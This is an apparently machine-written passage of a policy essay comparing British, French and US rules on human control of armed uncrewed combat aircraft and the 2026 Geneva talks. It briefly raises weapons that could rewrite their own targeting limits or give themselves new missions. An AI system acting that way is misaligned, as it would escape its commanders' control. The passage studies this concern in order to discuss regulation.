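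In its reply, the government gave more detail about human involvement, which it said spans a weapon's whole life. It includes policy, testing and training before use; targeting procedures, setting parameters and monitoring during use; and reports and investigations afterwards. All of these can make a weapon safer, but earlier testing cannot show that a school bus has since parked beside the launcher, and a later report comes too late to stop the attack.

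The government accepted that context should limit autonomy. It suggested that an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment. On that basis, prior consent would be easier to defend for radars in an empty desert than for vehicles near a town. The government also agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and promised to publish the minutes of its ethics panel.

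The British government rejected the call for a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, as Goldie had in 2022, on the grounds that existing humanitarian law was enough. It preferred to continue the UN talks in Geneva, where governments had recently asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2025, without deciding its form.

### The ministry's current rules on military AI

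Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, contains the detailed rules meant to put the 2022 policy into practice. The ministry again declined to adopt a single definition, this time of artificial intelligence, and instead described it generally as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data.

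That description is broad enough to cover target recognition software like that on Taranis or nEUROn, even if engineers wrote every rule by hand. The old doctrine classed rule-following systems as merely automated, but the current policy does not exclude them.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, also builds on the five principles of 2022. It describes continued work through the UN on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

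### Brontanax

On 22 July 2026 the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, unveiled BAE's Brontanax at the Farnborough air show. It is a collaborative combat aircraft, meant to fly uncrewed alongside crewed fighters. An RAF official told Jennings (*Farnborough 2026*, 2026) that the service would fly it in 2027. The demonstrator will inform Storm Fighter, the RAF's programme for an operational aircraft in the early 2030s. The official put the government's planned spending on such aircraft at £300 million.

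BAE intends Brontanax for electronic warfare and precision strikes on air and ground targets, according to UK Defence Journal (2026). Grosswald's *BAE Brontanax Aims at the GBP 300 Million Storm Fighter* reports that the company has so far paid for the prototype with its own money, and that a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander would operate the aircraft remotely. Aerospace Testing International reports that the first flights are expected in the second half of 2027, from an RAF site and in British airspace.

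| | Taranis | Brontanax |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Similar to a Hawk jet trainer | Similar to a Hawk jet trainer |
| Aim | To show what British industry could build | To prepare for an operational aircraft |
| Test site | Woomera, Australia | RAF site in Britain, planned |
| Controlled by | A mission commander and crew in a ground station | A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander at a distance |
| Approval of an attack | Mission commander validated each target | No details at the unveiling |

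BAE calls Brontanax "autonomous" (Naval News, *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax*), but it also used the word for a flight mode on Taranis, which still needed approval to attack. BAE gave no details of Brontanax's autonomy system or of how much the aircraft would do without human control (TWZ, *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK's Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, 2026). It gave little more detail when it unveiled Taranis, and the fullest account of that aircraft's approval sequence came six years later.

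Control from a Typhoon would put into practice an idea that BAE's Drew Steele raised at Farnborough in 2016. This arrangement would help with emissions control only if the fighter stayed fairly close. The published descriptions do not give the distance, the data rate or the uncrewed aircraft's response if contact fails.

The pilot would also have less attention to spare than the Taranis commander had. A BAE adviser told Breaking Defense (2026) that a picture of one Typhoon with four Brontanax was "indicative" of a future mission. If each drone needed one approval every ten minutes, the pilot would have to judge a target every two and a half minutes while flying a fighter. That workload could lead the RAF to rely on prior consent even when the radio works, and the 2022 policy would allow this where the context made it appropriate.

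This timing matches a 2011 forecast by the ministry's drafters, who expected uncrewed aircraft to be able to find and attack mobile targets independently, but "probably not much before 2030".

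## French policy after nEUROn

France has published an official definition of autonomous weapons, whereas the British government refused in 2024 to adopt one. The French definition would allow a stealthy aircraft to attack without contacting its crew, provided commanders had set its targets, area and time limits beforehand. nEUROn's design required an operator to confirm each target, but French policy does not explicitly require this.

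### The weapons France refuses to use

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, set out the French position in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April 2019. In *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (Parly, 2019), she refused to leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. She said such weapons could change the framework of their mission and even give themselves new missions.

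Parly promised that French military AI would respect international law, remain under sufficient human control and leave commanders permanently responsible. People would define and validate every weapon's rules of operation, use and engagement. She also said that fully autonomous weapons had no operational value for a country whose forces obey the law, so France gave up little by refusing them.

Parly announced a permanent ethics committee in the same speech, and in January 2020 the ministry asked it about autonomous weapons. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) separates two kinds:

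- A **lethal autonomous weapon system** can change its own rules of operation, particularly about which targets to engage, beyond a set framework of use. It can also act without a commander having assessed the situation.
- A **partially autonomous lethal weapon system** identifies, classifies and engages targets within limits of time and space, after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks.

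The committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons, because they would break the chain of command and there was no assurance that their use would comply with humanitarian law. It thought partially autonomous weapons could be legitimate, and listed the ability to penetrate strong air defences among their benefits.

Whether the policy permits a weapon therefore depends on who sets its limits. If a commander fixes them before takeoff, the weapon is permitted even if nobody approves the individual attacks. War on the Rocks called the definition's narrowness its most important feature. The British definition of 2011 was also criticized for its narrowness.

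The committee went further than the British ministry on safeguards, arguing that a weapon in the permitted class needed technical or organisational safeguards against misuse as well as good behaviour by its users. A drone able to rewrite its own limits would not become acceptable just because orders forbade it to do so. But the committee weakened this position by accepting that, in exceptional cases, a commander might find it useful for a weapon to override its specifications.

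### Where an aircraft like nEUROn falls

France took the committee's distinction to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under a treaty on conventional weapons. France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (2021) asked governments to renounce "fully" autonomous lethal weapons and to regulate "partially" autonomous ones. A 2024 proposal by France, Germany, Italy and four other countries kept both classes but covered only weapons that identify, select, track and attack targets "without further human intervention".

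The ethics committee quoted a broader definition from a French parliamentary report of July 2020. That definition covered any weapon that chose and engaged targets by itself in a changing environment.

| Definition | Person approves each target, as on nEUROn | Same aircraft, attacking within limits set before takeoff | Aircraft that can change its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary report, 2020 | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
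| Ethics committee, 2021 | Decision support, or partially autonomous | Partially autonomous, allowed with safeguards | Fully autonomous, refused |
| Joint proposal, 2024 | Outside the rules | Regulated | Prohibited |

nEUROn's own place in the committee's scheme is uncertain. The committee excluded software that identifies targets so that a person can decide whether to attack, which is what nEUROn's recognition software did. But nEUROn also carried a bomb and released it by itself once authorized, which brings it closer to a partially autonomous weapon.

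Removing the operator's approval would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon under the parliamentary definition, but a weapon that France could use with precautions under the other two definitions.

### What the conditions mean for a silent aircraft

The ethics committee reproduced definitions from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, which describes a "semi-autonomous" system whose mission may involve a "voluntary interruption in communication" for stealth, possibly until the mission is complete. If the break is unintended, the system must keep strictly to the last mission framework it received, which may include instructions to return or to wait for contact.

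Losing the link does not automatically cancel an attack. The joint doctrine centre left commanders to decide beforehand whether the framework should end the mission in that case.

The committee added its own conditions for partially autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander authorizes an aircraft to attack one type of missile launcher inside a 20 km by 20 km square between 10:00 and 10:40, and the aircraft flies there in radio silence.

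| What happens | Condition | What the aircraft could do |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a launcher of the listed type inside the square | It must stay within the framework | Attack without making contact |
| It finds a radar that is not on the list | Only the chain of command may change targets | Ignore it, or transmit and ask |
| The launcher drives out of the square | It may not leave the framework without the chain of command | Let it go, or transmit and ask |
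| An unexpected missile site fires at it | In an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly validate any new framework | Evade; fire back only if the framework already allowed it |
| Another drone is better placed to attack | It may not give that drone a mission outside the original framework | Pass on the launcher, but not the unlisted radar |

The same conditions govern changes to the rules of engagement, which the committee counted as part of the framework. Commanders may change the rules during the flight, but the aircraft may not. The committee also advised against letting machine-learning software keep learning during a mission, since it could begin to behave in ways the crew did not expect.

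During radio silence, a commander could send such changes but not confirm that they had arrived. The committee gave examples of ways to keep control, including constant communication, tracking, a device to abort the attack, and self-destruction if the link fails. A weapon need not have them all. Constant two-way contact is impossible during silence, and a self-destruction mechanism would have to distinguish planned silence from a lost link.

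The committee set no limit on how old the commander's assessment could be. At 210 metres a second, an aircraft takes about 32 minutes to fly 400 km to the search area. If it left just after the assessment, arrived at 10:00 and attacked at 10:40, the assessment would be about 72 minutes old, and these rules would not require a new one.

France (2024) gave the UN a stricter account of human control in some respects. People must approve any "substantial modification" of the mission and be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during its deployment. They must also be able to judge distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, the main legal tests for a strike. An aircraft that sends back no information for an hour fits poorly with the monitoring requirement. France did not explain whether one judgement made before takeoff could cover several attacks on targets that nobody had yet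 seen, and the case for a silent attack depends on the answer.

### Policy since 2024

France has mostly developed this position rather than changed it. In November 2024 it again proposed banning systems that act without any human subordination and regulating the rest (France, 2024). The joint proposal that seven countries made that year would have governments limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operations. These are the right things to limit for a silent aircraft, but the proposal gives no figures, so, like British policy, it would not distinguish a tight authorization from a loose one.

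The two governments differ more over international law. France wants a new protocol to the conventional weapons treaty, whereas Britain considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

At home, the ministry published a strategy in March 2024 to speed up military use of AI and set up an agency for it that May, according to the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025). The opinion adds nine principles and twelve recommendations on AI in general. The 2021 distinction remains the reference point for weapons, and the École de guerre économique's undated study *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif* also describes it that way.

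### A stealth drone for the Rafale

On 8 October 2024 Parly's successor, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft to accompany the F5, the next major version of France's Rafale fighter. Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* (2024) places the uncrewed aircraft after 2030, and Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, gave 2033 as the target.

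The company showed a model of the aircraft at the 2025 Paris Air Show. Army Recognition's *France's Upcoming Stealth UCAV* (2025) puts the aircraft's maximum takeoff weight at about 17.5 tonnes, two and a half times nEUROn's. The Ministère des Armées' *Rafale standard F5 premières commandes notifiées aux industriels* lists its roles as helping the Rafale enter defended airspace first, air combat, strikes on surface targets and suppression of enemy air defences.

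Dassault described the drone's control as "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)", according to FlightGlobal. It did not specify what the person would approve, and because the phrase describes control in general, it could cover routes or changes of mission as well as attacks. TWZ's *Stealthy uncrewed combat air vehicle to work alongside future French Rafale fighters* identified the person as the pilot in the Rafale's cockpit. This is TWZ's interpretation, and a sensible one for a drone designed to fly with a fighter, but a commander on the ground could also fill the role.

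### Approval from a nearby cockpit

nEUROn sent its target images to a ground station. For an aircraft at 10 km altitude, the Earth's curvature cuts off a direct link to a ground antenna at about 410 km. Between two aircraft at that height, the limit is about 820 km. A Rafale could therefore stay in direct contact with a drone deep in enemy airspace, where a ground station would need a satellite or a relay aircraft.

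The shorter link's benefit for emissions control depends on how close the Rafale can get to the drone. If an air defence radar can detect a Rafale at 300 km, it can detect a drone with a hundredth of the Rafale's radar signature at about 95 km. When each aircraft flies as close to the radar as it safely can along the same line, they are about 205 km apart. A link of that length needs about a quarter of the power of a 400 km link, whereas a 50 km link needs only one sixty-fourth. The distance between the aircraft grows if the drone goes on to attack the radar.

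With the Rafale behind it, the drone can also reduce its risk of detection by aiming its antenna backwards, away from the defences ahead. The Rafale must send its approval forwards, towards the enemy, but this message is tiny, and the enemy may already know roughly where the fighter is.

Controlling the drone from a cockpit shortens the link, but the drone must still send a picture if the pilot is to judge the target. Air combat would leave very little time for this. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each would close a 50 km gap in 83 seconds.

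Neither Dassault nor the ministry has published the link's frequencies, data rate or range, or the number of drones one crew would supervise. They have not explained who takes over if the Rafale is shot down, or whether a crew could authorize attacks on a class of targets before the drone goes silent. The ethics committee wanted planners to settle several such points when acquiring a weapon, including how it should behave if communications fail and how late a commander can cancel an attack. The answers may be in classified requirements.

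### Programmes in 2026

The drone's status is less firm than the 2024 announcement suggested. The ministry has awarded the first development contracts to Dassault, Thales and the engine maker Safran. But Trappier said in 2026 that the drone had not been officially launched, according to Militarnyi's *UAE Withdraws From Financing Rafale F5 Due to Restricted Access to Technology*. Air Data News' *France set to fund Rafale F5 alone* also reports only limited funding. These accounts can both be right, because early contracts pay for design work and do not commit France to building the aircraft.

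| Programme | Position in 2026 | Next dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rafale F5 | Preparatory contracts awarded in September | Full launch planned for the end of 2026; service between 2033 and 2035 |
| Stealth combat drone | First development contracts, no formal launch | Service around 2033 |
| Drone wingman trial | Planned by the French air force | 2028 |
| Franco-German-Spanish fighter | Abandoned in June | None |
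| French successor to the Rafale | France planning alone | Prototype phase from 2027; development from 2029 |

*Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (Boero, 2026) and FW MAG's *Dassault's summer pivot* give the dates for the F5. If the F5 arrives in 2035, a drone ready in 2033 would have to wait for it or fly with an older Rafale.

On 8 June 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to stop pursuing the joint fighter at the centre of the Future Combat Air System, as Boursorama's *Le Scaf abandonné* (2026) reported. The German policy institute DGAP traces the failure to a dispute between Dassault and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. The deadlock also held up work on engines, sensors and the "combat cloud", a network meant to connect crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

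Both governments had said they would keep the combat cloud, but Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback* (2026) treats it as lost because of Trappier's testimony to the French Senate that summer. Without it, France may have to build its own network for the Rafale and its drone. With a national system, France would at least not have to agree with Germany and Spain on whose officers could approve an attack by a shared drone.

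According to *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026), France has since set its own timetable for a new fighter, though it may still seek partners such as Sweden or India. Aviation Week's *France Broadens CCA Ambitions With 2028 Rafale Trial* (2026) reports that the air force will fly a collaborative combat aircraft with a Rafale in 2028. Business Standard's *France plans trials of AI-powered 'wingmen' for Rafale jets by 2028* (2026) describes the trial as part of a wider effort to team crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The trial could provide the first French evidence of how well a fighter crew can supervise a drone while flying its own aircraft.

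## United States policy after the X-45 and X-47B

In 2009, three years after the Pentagon cancelled the X-45C, the US Air Force published its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. The plan predicted that computers would react so much faster than people that crews would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". But it said political and military leaders had to settle the legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for a mistake, before machines could make lethal decisions.

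The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. It made only administrative changes in 2017, then replaced the text on 25 January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Neither version of the directive applies to unarmed platforms. The 2012 version therefore did not cover the X-47B, which made its first carrier launch six months after the directive appeared, and the current version does not cover the MQ-25 tanker.

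### Who selects the target

Under both versions, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A weapon that a person watches and can stop is still autonomous if it can do this without that person's input. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

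The American definitions depend on who selected the target, so a version of Taranis that did not need the commander's approval would have been autonomous under them. The British doctrine of 2011 would have called it only automated.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the targets that the operator has selected, decide when to fire, and home in on them. This covers almost everything that nEUROn and Taranis were designed to do between entering the search area and releasing a weapon, apart from the approval.

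The 2012 directive left "specific target group" undefined, which is why Just Security found the phrase unclear. In 2023 the department defined it as a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Under this definition, an operator can select a group by approving four launchers in a photograph, but not by approving every launcher of that model.

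### Human judgment and the senior review

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". Because the requirement includes commanders, a decision made well before takeoff could satisfy it. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

Military officers have misread Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said it required a person in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, called him "simply wrong".

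The US Department of Defense allows autonomous weapons but requires most of them to pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval for use in the field | The same three | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman |
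| Supervised defence exempt from review | Of crewed bases and platforms, without selecting people as targets | Of crewed bases and platforms, and also of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, against equipment only |
| Lost link | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Urgent need | Deputy secretary may waive the review, but not its legal part | Deputy secretary may waive the review; a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains |

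Under the 2023 policy, reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before approving use in the field, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Their evidence includes realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The X-45A flew against scripted signals and pre-identified targets, so its tests would not have provided that evidence.

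A demonstrator might never reach the policy review, because formal development begins only after an acquisition milestone or the preliminary design review. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the policy review did not cover science and technology work, and that collaborative combat aircraft were still experimental. The general rules on design and testing apply earlier.

It is hard to know how strict the review is, because outsiders cannot tell whether the "appropriate" standard has ever led officials to reject a design. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no programme had needed the review, or perhaps the department kept its reviews secret.

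### The lost-link rule of 2012

In 2012 the Department of Defense required that, if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorized operator had not previously selected.

Under the rule, the aircraft could still attack a target, such as a launcher, if an operator had approved the attack before the enemy jammed the radio. If the jamming began while the operator was still looking at the picture, the aircraft had to hold its fire. DARPA and the Air Force had left this point open in their 1998 requirements.

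The 2023 directive omits the 2012 rule against designing semi-autonomous aircraft to choose their own targets when the link fails. This changes less in practice than it appears to. An aircraft designed to do so works as an autonomous weapon in that mode, so the 2023 text requires senior review even if the aircraft is semi-autonomous the rest of the time. The 2012 rule was not an absolute ban either, since a design that broke it could also go to senior review.

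The 2012 rule explicitly required engineers to design for a lost link. The 2023 rule dropped that instruction, and its exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function. That leaves more room for argument about a system that picks a new target through a software fault. The department still counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels. It added that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

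The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, or else stop or get further input. The 2012 version mentioned only time. For example, an operator might approve an attack on a launcher inside a five-kilometre square until 10:20. If the link fails at 10:05 and the launcher drives out of the square at 10:10, the aircraft cannot get new instructions, so it has to give up the attack.

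### The definitions applied to the X-45A and prior consent

The directive did not exist when the X-45A flew, but its definitions help distinguish the X-45A's tests from the broader idea in the 1998 requirements.

The April 2004 drop was clearly semi-autonomous. An operator confirmed one target and authorized the aircraft to release its weapon. The aircraft then determined when it was in range, and the Defense Department lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

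The August 2005 exercise was also semi-autonomous. The team had identified the targets before the flight, and the pilot authorized the attack. The aircraft chose which of them would attack, but they did not choose the targets. Even if that one authorization covered both simulated attacks, the exercise would probably still be semi-autonomous, because people had already selected the individual targets.

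The **1998 idea of engaging pop-up threats on prior consent** could fall on either side, depending on what the person had consented to.

| What the person consented to | Category | Senior review under the 2023 directive? |
|---|---|---|
| One missile site, which a sensor found during the flight | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Any radar of a listed type in an area; crew can watch and stop each attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, if the aircraft is only defending itself; otherwise yes |
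| The same, in radio silence | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023 and is similar to the 1998 clause. Under the 2012 directive, an uncrewed aircraft that chose for itself which missile site to fire back at would have needed senior review. It may no longer need that review, provided the target is equipment and an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable.

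The department does not define "defending". The word easily covers firing at a radar that is guiding a missile towards the aircraft, but it does not easily cover searching for radars to attack, which was the main job planned for the X-45.

The exemption is hard to use under radio silence because the operator would not know that an attack had begun. Supervision in the directive's sense requires the aircraft to transmit, so a stealthy aircraft on a silent mission would probably need the full review before it could attack a class of targets.

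An approval of a single target can also become less reliable with time, because a mobile launcher may have driven far from where the operator saw it. Recognition software can find a launcher of the same model in the area, but it may not be able to tell whether it is the one the operator approved. Attacking the first match would then be, in effect, attacking any launcher of that type. The directive's limits on time and area are meant to prevent this, but the department sets no figures for them.

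### Policy for aircraft that fly with fighters

The 2023 directive appears to be the current one. GlobalSpec, a commercial supplier of technical standards, lists versions from 2012, 2017 and 2023 and none later, although its catalogue may be out of date.

Other Pentagon policy has moved towards faster adoption of AI. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. These terms limit a supplier's ability to restrict how the military uses its software, including in weapons. They do not replace the senior review, which depends on how a weapon selects targets, not on who wrote its software.

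The Air Force's first collaborative combat aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, had told the Associated Press in May 2024 that there would always be human oversight when such systems used weapons. That commitment is weaker than requiring a person to approve each attack, since a pilot who watches and can object also provides oversight.

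The directive is more specific than Kendall's promise, and it would treat these aircraft differently depending on how the Air Force used them:

- If the fighter pilot approves each target, the aircraft is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
- If it shoots down missiles aimed at the crewed fighter while the pilot supervises, it is autonomous, but the exemption for defending crewed platforms against time-critical attacks could apply.
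- If it attacks any air defence radar of a listed type without asking, it is autonomous and needs the full review.

A software change could be enough to switch between these uses. But a change in the rules of engagement would not be enough to unlock an autonomous mode, unlike in the British case that BAE's Clive Marrison raised in 2016. The directive covers weapons with both kinds of mode, and a commander needs specific approval to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories. Three senior officials would have to agree, or the deputy secretary would have to waive the review for urgent military need.

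This is a stronger procedural check than anything in Britain's 2022 policy. But it binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it, as it did in 2023.

The Navy has fewer control questions to settle for now because the MQ-25 is unarmed. An armed uncrewed carrier aircraft would need rules on who approves an attack and a way to find a carrier that has turned off its radios.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

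The directive leaves the United States free to develop autonomous weapons after review. A treaty could limit that freedom, and the American government opposed starting negotiations on one at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The conference instead told its expert group to draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature". 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, explains that the group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It must then recommend whether governments should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The previous mandate, from 2023, covered only the "elements" of an instrument, so drafting the instrument itself is a step forward, although the decision does not use the word "negotiate".

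The convention works by consensus, so every government had a veto. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both are partly right, because the conference agreed on more than it had in 2023, but the same veto will apply to the 2028 recommendation.

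The three governments whose companies led the four demonstrators wanted different things.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text that governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported on the opening day that both countries looked set to resist binding rules. On 29 October, both had voted against a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations, which passed with 163 votes in favour and five against.

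France wanted negotiations. It was one of 44 states for which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to the convention's meeting in November 2025. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the group considered the experts' draft text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". In October 2026 France joined about 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The Irish-led plan behind that call would have produced a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of talks.

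Britain stayed out of both groups. In its paper for the 2025 meeting, it called the expert discussions "constructive and detailed" (United Kingdom, 2025), but it has consistently argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. This puts it closer to the American position than to the French one on the need for a treaty.

The conference also endorsed the elements the experts had agreed to on 4 September. According to 日本時事新聞, these describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and timing.

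The meaning of "timing" could matter for a case like the April 2004 test, in which the X-45A chose the moment of release after the operator had cleared the attack. If "timing" means the decision to attack now, the operator made it, and the test falls outside the description. If it means the exact second of release, the aircraft chose it. The first reading is more sensible, because almost every guided weapon adjusts its own timing. An aircraft that received approval and then waited half an hour for a good opportunity would be a harder case.

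The elements also call for limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and for a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. An aircraft keeping radio silence could meet the limits, and it might be exempt from the requirement for a way to stop it because of the words "where feasible". The Red Cross complained that the experts had agreed on general principles but no prohibitions. It wanted to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people.

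Even a binding protocol would apply only to governments that joined it. If France joined and the United States did not, the protocol would limit a French drone's attacks in radio silence, while an American drone would still be subject only to the Pentagon's review and the existing law of war.
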